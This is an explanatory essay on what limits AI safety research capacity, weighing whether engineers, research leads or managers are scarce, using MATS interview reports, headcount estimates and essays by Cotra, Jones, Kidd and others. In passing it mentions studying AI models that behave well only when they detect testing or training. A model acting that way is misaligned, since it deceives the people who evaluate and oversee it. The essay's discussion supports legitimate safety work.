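# Capacity constraints and talent pipelines in AI safety research

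## Who does alignment research and what it means to be short of people

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its technical side deals with the systems themselves rather than the laws and policies that govern them. Most of this technical work is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers work at the companies that build large AI models, at government institutes, in university groups and at several dozen small organisations.

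Those who fund and run alignment research disagree about what holds it back. Some think the field needs more engineers. Others think it has plenty of engineers but too few experienced researchers to direct them. Still others blame a lack of good ideas, or of inputs such as computing power that hiring can't supply. The disagreement matters because a grant or training programme that relieves one shortage may do nothing for another. Much of the published evidence consists of interviews and head counts from organisations that themselves recruit or train researchers.

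### From a question to a paper

Most alignment research is now empirical, meaning that researchers run experiments on existing AI models. For example, a team might investigate whether a language model, an AI system that produces text, behaves well only when it detects that someone is testing it.

A research lead is an experienced researcher who chooses the questions, judges the results and directs others. The lead has to turn a worry about a model into a question that a few months of work can answer, such as whether the model refuses dangerous requests less often when they look like ordinary use. The lead also has to find out whether another group has already answered the question, and decide in advance what result would count as a yes. This work requires what people in the field call research taste. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, defines research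 taste in its report on 23 interviews from late 2025 as the ability to spot promising directions, give projects a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

Next, an engineer prepares two versions of each of 500 dangerous requests, one that reads like an exam question and one that reads like a message from a customer. The engineer's code sends all 1,000 to the model, stores the replies and has a second model label each reply as a refusal or an answer. A competent programmer could write this code in days, but other projects demand far more. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 paper, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic searched the inner workings of a commercial model for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. A member of that team later wrote, in a comment on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), that the paper would have been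 "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers. For that report, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the field on behalf of MATS. The report says company codebases are so large that many developers risk being overwhelmed by them.

A general machine learning engineer, someone skilled at building and running machine learning software but with no background in alignment research, could plausibly take on this step. People disagree about how many of the other steps such an engineer could take on.

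The first run of an experiment is rarely conclusive. The labelling model may label a polite partial answer as a refusal, or some of the rewritten requests may have lost the dangerous part. Someone reads a sample of replies by hand, fixes the software, runs the experiment again and then tries a second AI model to see whether the pattern holds. Speed matters because each run suggests the next. According to yams and colleagues, the best people at this work make strong predictions about results and know what they will run as soon as computing time is available.

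Suppose the model refuses 92% of the exam-like requests and 81% of the ordinary-looking ones. The 11-point gap fits the worry, but it could also have arisen because the rewriting made the requests sound more innocent. To separate the two explanations, the lead asks for a third set of requests that look like ordinary use but that independent readers rate as just as dangerous as the exam versions. If the gap shrinks to two points on that set, most of the effect came from the wording. An engineer new to the subject might chart the first result correctly and never think of the second explanation.

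The lead then decides what to do next. If the gap remains, the team may look for the cue the model reacts to, or write up what it has. If it disappears, someone has to stop a project that colleagues have spent two months on, which also takes judgement.

Research managers support this work by planning, coaching and coordinating, without necessarily setting the scientific direction. They get engineers access to computers, notice when a project has stalled, and settle who writes which part of the paper. In a very small team, the founder usually does these things. Yams and colleagues found that the need for a separate manager becomes strong as an organisation approaches 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same amount shared among several people.

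In practice, teams divide the work less neatly, and many leads write their own code. Large AI companies also separate safety research from the implementation of its results in products, which MATS describes as distinct roles. For example, implementation staff have to reduce harmful output without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for these posts, and the work is hard to learn from outside because it depends on internal systems.

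### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Yams and colleagues sort alignment researchers into three types, and MATS's names for these types recur throughout the debate about talent shortages.

- **Connectors** create new research agendas, an agenda being a connected set of questions and methods that a team pursues over years. They link theory to experiment, and they choose experiments on the strength of a worked-out view of the problem. Most can also design and run experiments themselves. One example is Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group.
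- **Iterators** run experiments quickly, usually on an agenda that already exists, and let each result guide the next. The report's central example is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of empirical projects. A beginner of this type may work on something simply because others call it useful. With experience, many become choosier and more ambitious.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful as researchers but are at their best managing people and projects, or communicating. The report names no individual here and offers MATS's own staff as the example. Its research managers support newcomers' projects and introduce them to people elsewhere in the field.

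A research lead may be a Connector or an experienced Iterator, and a research manager is typically an Amplifier. General engineers fit less easily. One of the report's co-authors, replying to the Anthropic researcher, placed research engineers close to Iterators but with different technical requirements. According to the report, few people belong purely to one type, and skills converge with experience. MATS uses the scheme to decide whom to admit and how to train them, so the scheme reflects the jobs that existing organisations offer. A reader of the report raised a related objection, that asking those organisations what they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

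### Turning people away while short of people

A binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if it were increased while the others stayed at their present amounts. By this definition, a field can reject nearly everyone who applies and still be short of people.

Take an invented field in which every project needs one engineer for a year and a quarter of a research lead's time. One lead can then direct four engineers. With *L* leads and *E* engineers available, the field completes

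projects per year = min(4*L*, *E*),

that is, whichever of the two numbers is smaller. Let there be 10 leads, and so 40 engineering posts. Engineers already fill 35 of them, and 200 others, all competent, apply for the remaining five. The field turns away 195 of the 200, or 97.5%, and completes 40 projects. If 100 more good engineers apply the next year, it still completes 40 and its rejection rate goes up. If one more lead arrives, it completes 44. Engineers would become the limit only once the field had 59 leads, because the 235 engineers available could no longer fill every post.

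In practice, leads and engineers can do some of each other's work, which the formula doesn't allow for. An engineer who learns to design follow-up experiments might need only an eighth of a lead's time. If all the engineers learned this, the same 10 leads could direct 80 projects. Training engineers further can therefore ease a shortage of leads, even where recruiting more engineers cannot. Leads also sometimes spend their days writing code that an engineer could have written. A new lead may take years to develop and a new engineer months, so a funder should compare how much extra research the same sum would buy if spent on developing leads or engineers.

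Still, the inputs seem to work better together. The same MATS report co-author argued in the comments that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would get more done in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) than 30 Iterators. This is an experienced observer's opinion, and nobody has tested it.

Fellowships are paid programmes, lasting some months, in which newcomers do a research project under a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, puts the acceptance rate at many of them below 3%, a figure from research that the reviewer had not yet published. Many fellowships still tend to admit fewer people than they have room for. Even so, the review forecasts that they will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026.

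A low acceptance rate can have different causes. In the invented field, the applicants were good and lacked only supervisors, which is roughly what employers described to MATS in 2025. For generalist jobs, such as running an organisation's operations, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports anecdotally that many openings attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. More supervisors would not help there. Selection is also partly luck, because reviewers with thousands of applications can give each one little time. Multiple applications lower the rate too, since a person who applies to six programmes and enters one adds five rejections to the total.

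### How many people there are

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 FTEs worked in technical AI safety research. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he estimated about 600, with another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. He lists 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active. The curves he fitted to data from 2010 to 2025 give annual growth of 24% in technical organisations and 21% in technical FTEs.

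More than half of these organisations have five or fewer FTEs. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 account for 243 of the 604 active FTEs, or 40%. Much of the growth has therefore come from new teams, and each one needs a leader.

McAleese estimated the staff numbers from outside, making what he called "an intuitive guess" for each organisation based on its team page, LinkedIn and its research output. For large companies he also used published research agendas, and he included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Together these three companies, which build some of the most capable AI models, make up only 14% of his total.

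Several readers thought this estimate was too low. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating fast-growing companies, and that staff who spend some of their time on safety could add significantly to the effective number. He may also have undercounted the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which he lists at 50 people. AISI advertises more than 100 technical staff, though its figure may be more recent and may cover a wider range of work. Counting from a list of organisations also misses university researchers who work on alignment but don't belong to any listed group.

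Another reader's argument for an undercount is weaker than it looks. It relies on McAleese's estimate for 2016, which rose from under 50 people in the first analysis to over 100 in the second. The reader reasoned that if later searches keep finding people who were there all along, the present count may be 50 to 100% too low, which would put the true figure between 900 and 1,200. But McAleese changed his model in the second analysis as well as adding organisations. The old model had each organisation grow steadily from one person, while the new one assigns its present size to every year since its founding. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers therefore appear in 2010, the year the company began, which raises the early figures without adding any newly found researchers.

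It also affects the growth rate, because inflated counts for the early years flatten the curve, so 21% probably underestimates past growth. A doubling from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year, but that may be an overestimate, because the longer 2025 list may include people whom the 2022 list missed. The technical total could also overstate the number of people doing alignment research in the narrow sense, since it includes forecasting, computer security and 20 FTEs at MATS, where much of the work is supporting other people's research. The number doing safety work of any kind may still be larger than the total.

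There is only a partial count for 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column that also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The big AI companies declined to give staff numbers, so the estimates come from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searches LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Anthropic's share is 119, three times McAleese's figure, but Glass.ai used a much wider definition. It included people who protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but did not provide better ones.

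No comparable figure covers the whole field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which drew on material collected in late April 2026, lists a reasonably reliable estimate for that year among the things someone should publish. Growth of 21% would bring McAleese's count of 604 to about 730. Even an exact total would not settle the argument about shortages, because neither McAleese nor Glass.ai sorted people by role. Both would count 600 people in a field of that size, whether it had 30 research leads or 150.

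## The case that general engineers can expand capacity

In the invented field with 10 leads and 235 engineers, another 100 engineers added nothing. People who want to bring more engineers into alignment research think the real field is different. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on existing AI models.
2. Most of the work in those experiments is engineering.
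3. A good engineer with no background in alignment can learn to do it within months.
4. One research lead can direct several such engineers.

If all four are true, and there are organisations to employ the newcomers, a larger pool of engineers means more research. Some people who make this argument want software engineers, who would have to learn machine learning, while others want machine learning specialists, who would only have to learn about alignment.

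### Cotra on work that could absorb engineers

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a detailed case for retraining software engineers. This was her own view, and Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to prioritise the kind of work she proposed. Her example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Its training text contained so much about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but in practice it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to work out how to get the model's best advice and how to recognise it, even if the model had more information about illness than they did. She saw this as practice for supervising AI systems that surpass people at almost everything.

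She called one type of project sandwiching, because the model is better at some task than one group of people and worse than another. For example, expert programmers first train a model to write short pieces of code by showing it solutions and rating its attempts. The researchers then try to train an equally good model with the help of people who can't program. They might have other models explain the code to these people, or split each problem into parts small enough for them to judge.

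Cotra thought such work would mostly require software and machine learning engineering, dealing with the contractors who give feedback, and common sense. A strong software engineer could plausibly retrain in 6 to 12 months and start contributing. She expected fewer people could contribute to theoretical research, which she found foggy and very hard to advance without a particular kind of inspiration or taste. Mainstream work on making models reliable and understandable was often too mathematical to be an easy way in.

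She also expected the supply of projects to keep growing, because every new model, and every new task that a model might do well, gives researchers another case to study. This kind of alignment work could therefore remain a constant share of all machine learning activity as the field grows, and she gave 1% or 5% as examples.

In 2021, only a few organisations offered such roles. She considered this a big bottleneck and suggested creating more of these organisations or rapidly expanding the existing ones. Without new posts, retraining more engineers would only have increased the number of applicants. She also thought that early recruits would make later ones more useful, because in a nearly empty area newcomers have no one to mentor them and experienced people have no one to hire.

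Research leads still matter in Cotra's version because they may need to supply the taste and judgement that keep the work well aimed, while "a number of people" under each of them do the daily work. She didn't say how many, but one lead could supervise many engineers if the engineers can check much of their own progress. Suppose the model trained by programmers solves 80% of a set of puzzles and the one trained by non-programmers solves 55%. An engineer who tries a new way of explaining code to the non-programmers can rerun the test and see whether the gap has narrowed, without asking the lead. But someone still has to decide whether closing that gap would teach anyone how to supervise a far more capable system.

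Cotra admitted that she had not designed her projects to catch a model that behaves well in training only because it knows it is in training. She also reported that researchers had mixed opinions of this kind of work. Paul Christiano, who had led a similar project at OpenAI, thought his own theoretical work was a better use of his time, but considered her kind of work among the best types of alignment research that could grow to include many people. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its theoretical work, were more cautious.

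She had in mind only software engineers who cared about long-term risks from AI and came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She thought an engineer who used human feedback to improve Facebook's news feed would be much less likely to spend a career on the questions that matter for those risks.

### A shortage of engineers at Anthropic

By late 2021, at least one employer was struggling to fill posts of roughly this kind. Jones (2021), then an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of great engineers limited the company's safety work. Anthropic also wanted more researchers and operations staff, but he singled out engineers as the constraint. He had heard the same from several other AI safety organisations.

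Jones argued that AI safety work had changed faster than its workforce. Before GPT-3, people worried about advanced AI could do little more than predict what might go wrong. With GPT-3, they could look for early signs of those problems in a real system. But such experiments need a lot of custom software, and Jones described projects with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to handle software on that scale.

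The size of the code also changed who could do the early, exploratory part of a project. Jones described an older arrangement in which a researcher wrote a rough prototype and handed it to engineers to clean up. At Anthropic, even the prototype took serious engineering, so the company did not firmly separate researchers from engineers. One of its most research-focused staff spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs on different computers communicate, and some of its most engineering-focused staff spent weeks studying how models learned and trying variations in their design.

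Jones suggested that engineers ask themselves whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library such as PyTorch, which provides shared code for building AI models. They would submit the work as a pull request, a code change that the library's maintainers review before accepting. Jones liked this test because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. He said that anyone who could pass it, or could get there with a month or two of effort, should apply. When he met candidates in person, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future and looked for a nuanced answer.

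The test requires no alignment research and no previous job in machine learning. In the comments, Jones estimated that a software engineer who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time study before a lack of machine learning knowledge was no longer the main obstacle to getting hired as a machine learning engineer. People without the mathematics would need longer, but he found it harder to estimate how long.

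Even so, Jones wanted more than an ordinary programmer. One reader was puzzled by the shortage, because most people at effective altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that many didn't know about the need, and that many lacked experience with numerical software or with programs that run across many computers. Anthropic was also looking for "very, very good" engineers, and it required staff to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. Jones accepted that this location rule lost the company some talent, but thought the benefit to its culture outweighed the loss. Part of the shortage therefore came from Anthropic's own choices about whom to hire and where.

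Jones was recruiting for Anthropic when he wrote the essay. Six days later, he called it a "long-form pitch for the role" in a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), and pointed readers to the job advertisement. Anthropic's willingness to pay for more engineers is evidence that it needed them. But a recruiter has less reason to discuss how many new engineers the existing researchers could direct, and Jones didn't discuss it. Anthropic also builds its own large models, so its need for engineers doesn't show that a team of four testing other companies' models over the internet needs the same people.

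His claim is also harder to interpret because the line between researchers and engineers is blurred. If Anthropic's engineers were choosing experiments and interpreting the results, they were doing some of a research lead's work. The company may then have been short of people who could do both jobs, and engineers who could only write code would not have filled the gap.

### Aschenbrenner and the appeal to machine learning experts

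Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2023 that alignment was a machine learning problem and that hardly anyone capable was working on it. He accepted an estimate of about 300 technical AI safety researchers, the same number McAleese had reached the year before. He guessed that 100,000 people were doing machine learning research of all kinds, roughly 300 for each safety researcher, and supported the guess by noting that 30,000 people had attended a single machine learning conference in 2021. He counted about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 employees on the team working on how to align more capable systems.

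He was even more critical of what the 300 were doing. He thought much of it was too theoretical, too slow, or likely to fail once AI systems surpassed their human supervisors. Progress in machine learning had come from experiments, often guided by intuition and crude tricks, and he expected progress in alignment to come the same way. He argued that the lack of a solution didn't show the problem was intractable, because the effort spent on alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

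If alignment research employed 1% of Aschenbrenner's 100,000 people, the lower of the shares Cotra had mentioned, it would have 1,000 people, more than three times as many as he thought were working on it. At 5%, it would have 5,000. Even if his guess of 100,000 was too high by half, 5% would still be far more people than the field had in 2023.

But the 100,000 are only possible recruits, and Aschenbrenner wanted the very best of them. He attributed the small size of OpenAI's team to a shortage of great alignment researchers, saying the company would love to hire more. Before anyone could run the experiments he admired, someone also had to find a method that might still work when people can no longer check a model's answers, and then design a test of it on current models. His argument gives good reasons to bring accomplished machine learning researchers into alignment, but much less support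 for hiring engineers to carry out other people's ideas.

OpenAI made a similar appeal a few months later in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which lists Aschenbrenner as a contributor. The company announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It called this "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and said great machine learning experts would be critical to solving it, even if they had never worked on alignment. It also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. Like Jones's essay, the announcement was partly a job advertisement for research engineers and research scientists.

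Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, divided alignment research into two parts in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. One part looked to him like ordinary machine learning: writing code for experiments, running them and looking at the results. The other was deciding which experiments would help and what to do after each result. Leike thought the second part involved a lot of work, and that speeding it up could have a large effect because experts still disagreed about the most promising directions. He nevertheless wanted to hire people new to alignment, and said they had plenty of scope to contribute.

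Leike didn't plan to hire many people. The team had about 20, might reach 30 by the end of 2023 and probably wouldn't pass 100 within the four years. He expected most of the extra work to come from AI systems that did research themselves.

Far more people elsewhere in OpenAI were already doing a related kind of work. Leike told Filan that a group within the old alignment team used to align the company's most capable models. After ChatGPT succeeded, many other teams took over this work, and he thought it now involved more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds. This fit part of Cotra's prediction, that making models more useful with human feedback could employ many engineers. But she had also warned that a company would choose easier problems than an alignment researcher would. For example, it would hire the best available people to judge the model's answers instead of learning how less knowledgeable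 people could do so. The growth at OpenAI shows that a company will pay for such work when it improves a product, but not how much alignment research the work produced.

### What an engineer could do first

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, makes a more modest case in its recent advice to experienced software engineers. It suggests three ways to help without deep knowledge of machine learning. These place different demands on research leads, which matters if leads are scarce.

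Engineers can make existing experiments larger and faster. A researcher who has tested an idea on 1,000 examples may want to run it on millions, and an engineer can spread that work over many computers. If a run fails halfway, the researcher may lose a night's work, so an engineer can make the software retry failed steps. BlueDot imagines raising the use of the chips that run AI models from 30% of capacity to 90%. In the best case, a three-day experiment would then take one day, and the lead researcher could choose the next experiment two days sooner.

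General engineers can also build tools that many researchers share. TransformerLens, for example, gives researchers standard functions for examining the inside of a model, which BlueDot says can cut an experiment from hours of custom programming to minutes. BlueDot advises engineers to treat researchers as customers and ask what slows them down. One good tool might save time for dozens of teams, and its author wouldn't need weekly supervision from one of their leads. In the invented field, where each project took a quarter of a lead's time, a tool that cut this to a fifth would let the same 10 leads direct 50 projects instead of 40.

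The remaining option is to work on research directly. An engineer might repeat a published experiment with one change, or check whether a safety technique that works on one company's model also works on another's. These results help other researchers decide which findings to rely on. BlueDot says designing new training methods, proposing radically new ways to understand models and leading research directions take far more expertise in machine learning.

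BlueDot's companion guide describes a first project that takes 20 to 40 hours and tells engineers not to worry too much about originality, since good research taste takes months to develop. They can repair a shared tool, repeat a finding or fix the broken code behind a published paper. One reader pointed out that choosing a suitable paper could use up much of the time. The engineer has to judge which results are worth repeating and feasible to repeat, and an experienced researcher would usually help with that.

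The article's writer works in neither engineering nor AI safety research and relied on comments from seven named people. BlueDot wrote the article for graduates of its own course, so BlueDot too has an interest in persuading engineers that they are needed. Still, the main claims are limited and easy to check, because an engineer can look up which problems a tool's maintainers want fixed and see whether they accept the fix.

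In *AI safety technical research*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours similarly says that strong software engineers could apply right away for jobs contributing to experiments, even without a background in machine learning. It points people who want to become research leads to a doctorate from one of the top 10 machine learning programmes, which suggests it doesn't expect most engineers to become leads just by joining a team.

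These estimates of how fast an engineer can get started differ because they are for different goals. BlueDot estimates 20 to 40 hours for a small first contribution. Jones estimates that someone with the right mathematics would need a few months to reach the standard for a job in machine learning engineering, and Cotra estimates that a software engineer would need 6 to 12 months to start contributing to the projects she described. None of them estimated how long it takes to learn to lead research. These are also informed guesses, which researchers could test against records of engineers who made the move.

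### Which premises are in dispute

Nearly everyone accepts that experiments now make up much of alignment research, but critics dispute whether experiments on current models address the hardest part of the problem. If these experiments don't, adding engineers would produce more papers but little progress towards controlling far more capable systems.

People also disagree about whether engineering limits the amount of research, even where it takes most of the hours. They disagree too about how much of a lead's judgement a good engineer can learn within months, and how many engineers one lead can direct before the quality of the work falls.

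The argument also depends on employers having enough posts. Cotra thought in 2021 that too few organisations could take on retrained engineers, and it is disputed whether the field has since created enough posts for the people it trains. Cotra and Jones also both assume that people will write most of the code. AI systems now write a growing share of it, and researchers disagree about whether this makes human engineers less necessary or lets each of them do more.

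## The case that research leads and managers are the scarce input

Jones thought a shortage of engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, thinks engineers are comparatively easy to train or hire and that the field lacks people to lead them. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a set of brief notes for a discussion, Kidd argued that more research should run in parallel, that a shortage of good research leads prevents this, and that mentoring is the best way to produce more leads.

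### Why more lines of research would need more leads

Kidd gave five reasons for wanting more separate lines of research. If very capable AI arrived soon, the existing teams might not have time to work through their ideas one after another. Backing several agendas that would fail for different reasons was also safer. The field had no agreed framework yet and needed more plans, especially for the worst case. New funders needed people who understood alignment to run organisations, and might choose worse candidates if none were available. Finally, he thought alignment organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its ability to manage research loses focus.

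The last reason matters most for the argument about engineers, because it implies that each new group of engineers needs its own lead.

As evidence of a shortage, Kidd pointed to Redwood Research, an alignment organisation that had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. MIRI, by contrast, hired five people immediately after one new researcher joined, despite a long hiring freeze. Few people had founded alignment organisations, although interest in the subject was enormous. Anthropic's safety teams were still small, even though the company was hiring a lot.

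The MIRI example fits the argument best, because one person's arrival seems to have created five posts. But Kidd didn't say whether MIRI had other reasons to start hiring again. The Anthropic example is weak, since a company can keep its safety teams small by putting new staff elsewhere. The point about founders is dated, because new teams have supplied much of the field's growth since 2023.

Kidd also explained why engineers can't easily do without a lead. Someone has to maintain a threat model (an account of how AI might cause harm) and a theory of how the research would help prevent that harm. In most sciences, experiments soon show whether an idea is wrong. Kidd thought alignment research had little of this "ground truth", with interpretability as a possible exception. Many projects that engineers could start right away might also make AI more capable, so someone has to weigh the benefit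 against the risk. Someone also has to work out whether the old agenda still makes sense when a new kind of AI system appears.

Kidd thought the supply of engineers was easier to expand. Bootcamps such as MLAB and ARENA, which teach machine learning skills to people interested in alignment, rely on plentiful machine learning tutors rather than scarce alignment researchers. Engineers also cost less than scientists, while leads attract outside money. Kidd thought that people who contribute to someone else's project don't need to share its aims as closely as the lead does, which widens the pool of candidates. Cotra, by contrast, had wanted engineers who already cared about long-term risks.

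### Faster projects or more of them

Kidd called research contributors "a serial bottleneck" and leads "a parallel bottleneck." He didn't elaborate, but he presumably meant that extra contributors speed up each line of research, while extra leads allow more lines to run at once.

Suppose answering one research question takes 12 months of engineering, which several engineers can share, and three months of a lead's thinking, which nobody can share. With *n* engineers, the question takes

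months per question = 3 + 12/*n*.

In an invented example, one lead with four engineers needs six months per research question and answers six in three years. With eight engineers, the lead needs four and a half months per question and answers eight. If a second lead joins instead and each takes two of the original four engineers, each team needs nine months per question, and together they also answer eight. Adding one lead here raises output as much as adding four engineers, and the two leads can try different approaches.

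The result depends on the starting point. If a lead has only one engineer, each question takes 15 months. Adding a second engineer cuts this to nine, while a second lead would have nobody to run the experiments. The goal matters too. A funder who already knew which approach would work and wanted results quickly would have good reason to hire engineers for that team. Kidd's preference for leads therefore depends on his view that the field should try more approaches.

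Kidd's remedy was to place future leads with experienced researchers and a group of peers, which is also what MATS offers. A mentor can give quick feedback, steer a newcomer away from predictable mistakes and pass on knowledge that nobody has written down. If Kidd is right, the shortage will ease slowly, because the people who can train new leads are already in short supply.

### What employers told MATS in 2024

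MATS then put the question to employers. Yams and colleagues began their study because they kept hearing that AI safety was mainly short of research leadership, and Kidd managed and edited the project. The team held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes in the winter and spring of 2024. They promised interviewees anonymity and published what they considered the shared view rather than individual answers.

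In a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said MATS had tried to interview the most senior safety person it could get at every AI safety organisation it could find that was hiring. He described the 31 interviewees as lab leads and hiring managers, though the published report also lists funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. Choosing organisations that were hiring makes sense for a study of jobs, but it leaves out any that had stopped hiring because nobody could supervise new staff, and any that were never founded.

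The answers varied with the type of organisation:

| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (under 10 FTEs) | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10 to 30 FTEs) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

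Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, although they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did.

Only the growing organisations considered managers their greatest need. Yams and colleagues concluded that the claim about research leadership was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that needed more leadership time, and even there people skills often mattered more than deep research insight. Small organisations had usually formed around a founder's ideas and had plenty to work on.

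The small organisations' preference for Iterators over engineers is evidence that engineering skill alone is not enough. A general engineer may have to wait for the founder to choose the next experiment. But engineers can become Iterators. Most Iterators had already done well in another field, often as highly productive engineers. The report says that recruits from outside can need six months or more of training, which is close to Cotra's estimate for software engineers.

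Some of the demand for Iterators is also demand for leadership. Safety teams at the large companies had a backlog of planned experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They most wanted experienced Iterators who could both run the planned experiments and design new ones, and designing experiments is partly a research lead's job.

A shortage of managers can be the binding constraint even when employers ask for more Iterators than managers. One of the report's co-authors said in the comments that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The co-author thought each agenda could probably take on more than 100 Iterators if not for a shortage of managers and, to a lesser extent, money. If so, employers need the 10 managers before they can take on the 50 Iterators.

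Anthropic's interpretability team had reached a similar conclusion about itself. In its April 2024 update, which one of its members pointed to in the comments, the team called managers its most important hire and said management capacity would probably limit its growth. Candidates needed experience in research or engineering, skill at managing people and projects, and enthusiasm for the team's agenda. This is better evidence than an anonymous interview because a named employer was describing its own needs in public.

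Almost nobody wanted to hire Connectors, which seems to contradict Kidd's memo. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" researcher would help, said the ideas would have to be really good. But an organisation built around one founder's agenda has little use for a second founder. Yams and colleagues deliberately said little about the people needed to start new organisations, so their interviews couldn't test whether the field should have more agendas.

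People who fund independent researchers had a different view from Kidd's. They said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising existing directions, rather than many speculative new agendas.

MATS decided to favour Iterators when choosing participants because they were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. It expected that, with enough experience, Iterators would often suit Connector jobs too. It also decided not to screen out potential Amplifiers. MATS, Kidd's own programme, therefore mostly trained people to do research on existing agendas, in the hope that some would later lead.

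### The second round of interviews

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He analysed their answers and wrote the report, with guidance and editing from Kidd. MATS chose organisations that it thought covered the main parts of the field, including AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical work. Teichman called the report a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study".

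His central finding was that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others well. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality suffers, so an employer with money for more staff may still be unable to use them. Employers respond by choosing people who need little supervision, which makes it harder for juniors to get experience. At some large organisations, however, internal limits on head count prevented hiring even when they had supervisors available.

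On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd gave a similar account of fast-growing organisations. Hiring managers told MATS that they had the money and a clear need but that candidates didn't meet their standard. According to Kidd, they mainly ask whether a new person would be worth the extra management and could soon take on some of that management. An engineer who writes good code but needs a lot of guidance may therefore be less useful than a slightly weaker programmer who could lead a small team within a year.

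The shortage of leadership seemed more widespread than in the first round. In 2024 it mostly affected mid-sized organisations, but in 2025 Teichman described it as a major limit on technical organisations generally. Opinions of Connectors had also changed. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but Teichman said in the comments that the large AI companies were now looking for Iterators with exceptional research taste, or for people who combined the strengths of Iterators and Connectors.

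Some of these differences may come from how the studies were done. Teichman included more policy work and didn't rank needs by type of organisation. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In 2024, interviewees disagreed about future needs. In 2025, most technical organisations expected demand for Connectors to rise, but a few weeks later Kidd predicted on The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the most wanted type within a year or two. He said his forecast was based on his own expectations about AI progress. Both types could be in demand, but they would need different training.

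### Why managers and founders might stay scarce

A shortage of managers is puzzling because other industries train so many. Yams and colleagues found that organisations often successfully hired Amplifiers with little exposure to AI safety, but thought it nearly impossible to hire Connectors that way, since people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a lot of time on it. Yet too few managers were coming in from other fields, and too few technical staff were moving into management.

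80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026, calls research management a substantial bottleneck and suggests this is because people drawn to AI safety usually want to do research themselves rather than manage other people's. But it says a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. Experienced project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well if they have some familiarity with the research.

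The list also includes people outside research teams, including executives who have managed and expanded teams of at least 30 people, founders, communicators, mid-career professionals and people in support roles. If a new operations director takes over budgets and hiring, a founder who is also the research lead can spend more time on research. The organisation can then get more research leadership without finding another research lead.

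Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) attributes much of the shortage to status. He argues that researchers in AI safety often get more prestige, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers than people who build organisations. He also argues that people who worry about AI disasters tend to be cautious and drawn to theory, while founders have to take risks, and that some funders have deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. If pay is part of the problem, employers could address that part themselves by paying managers more.

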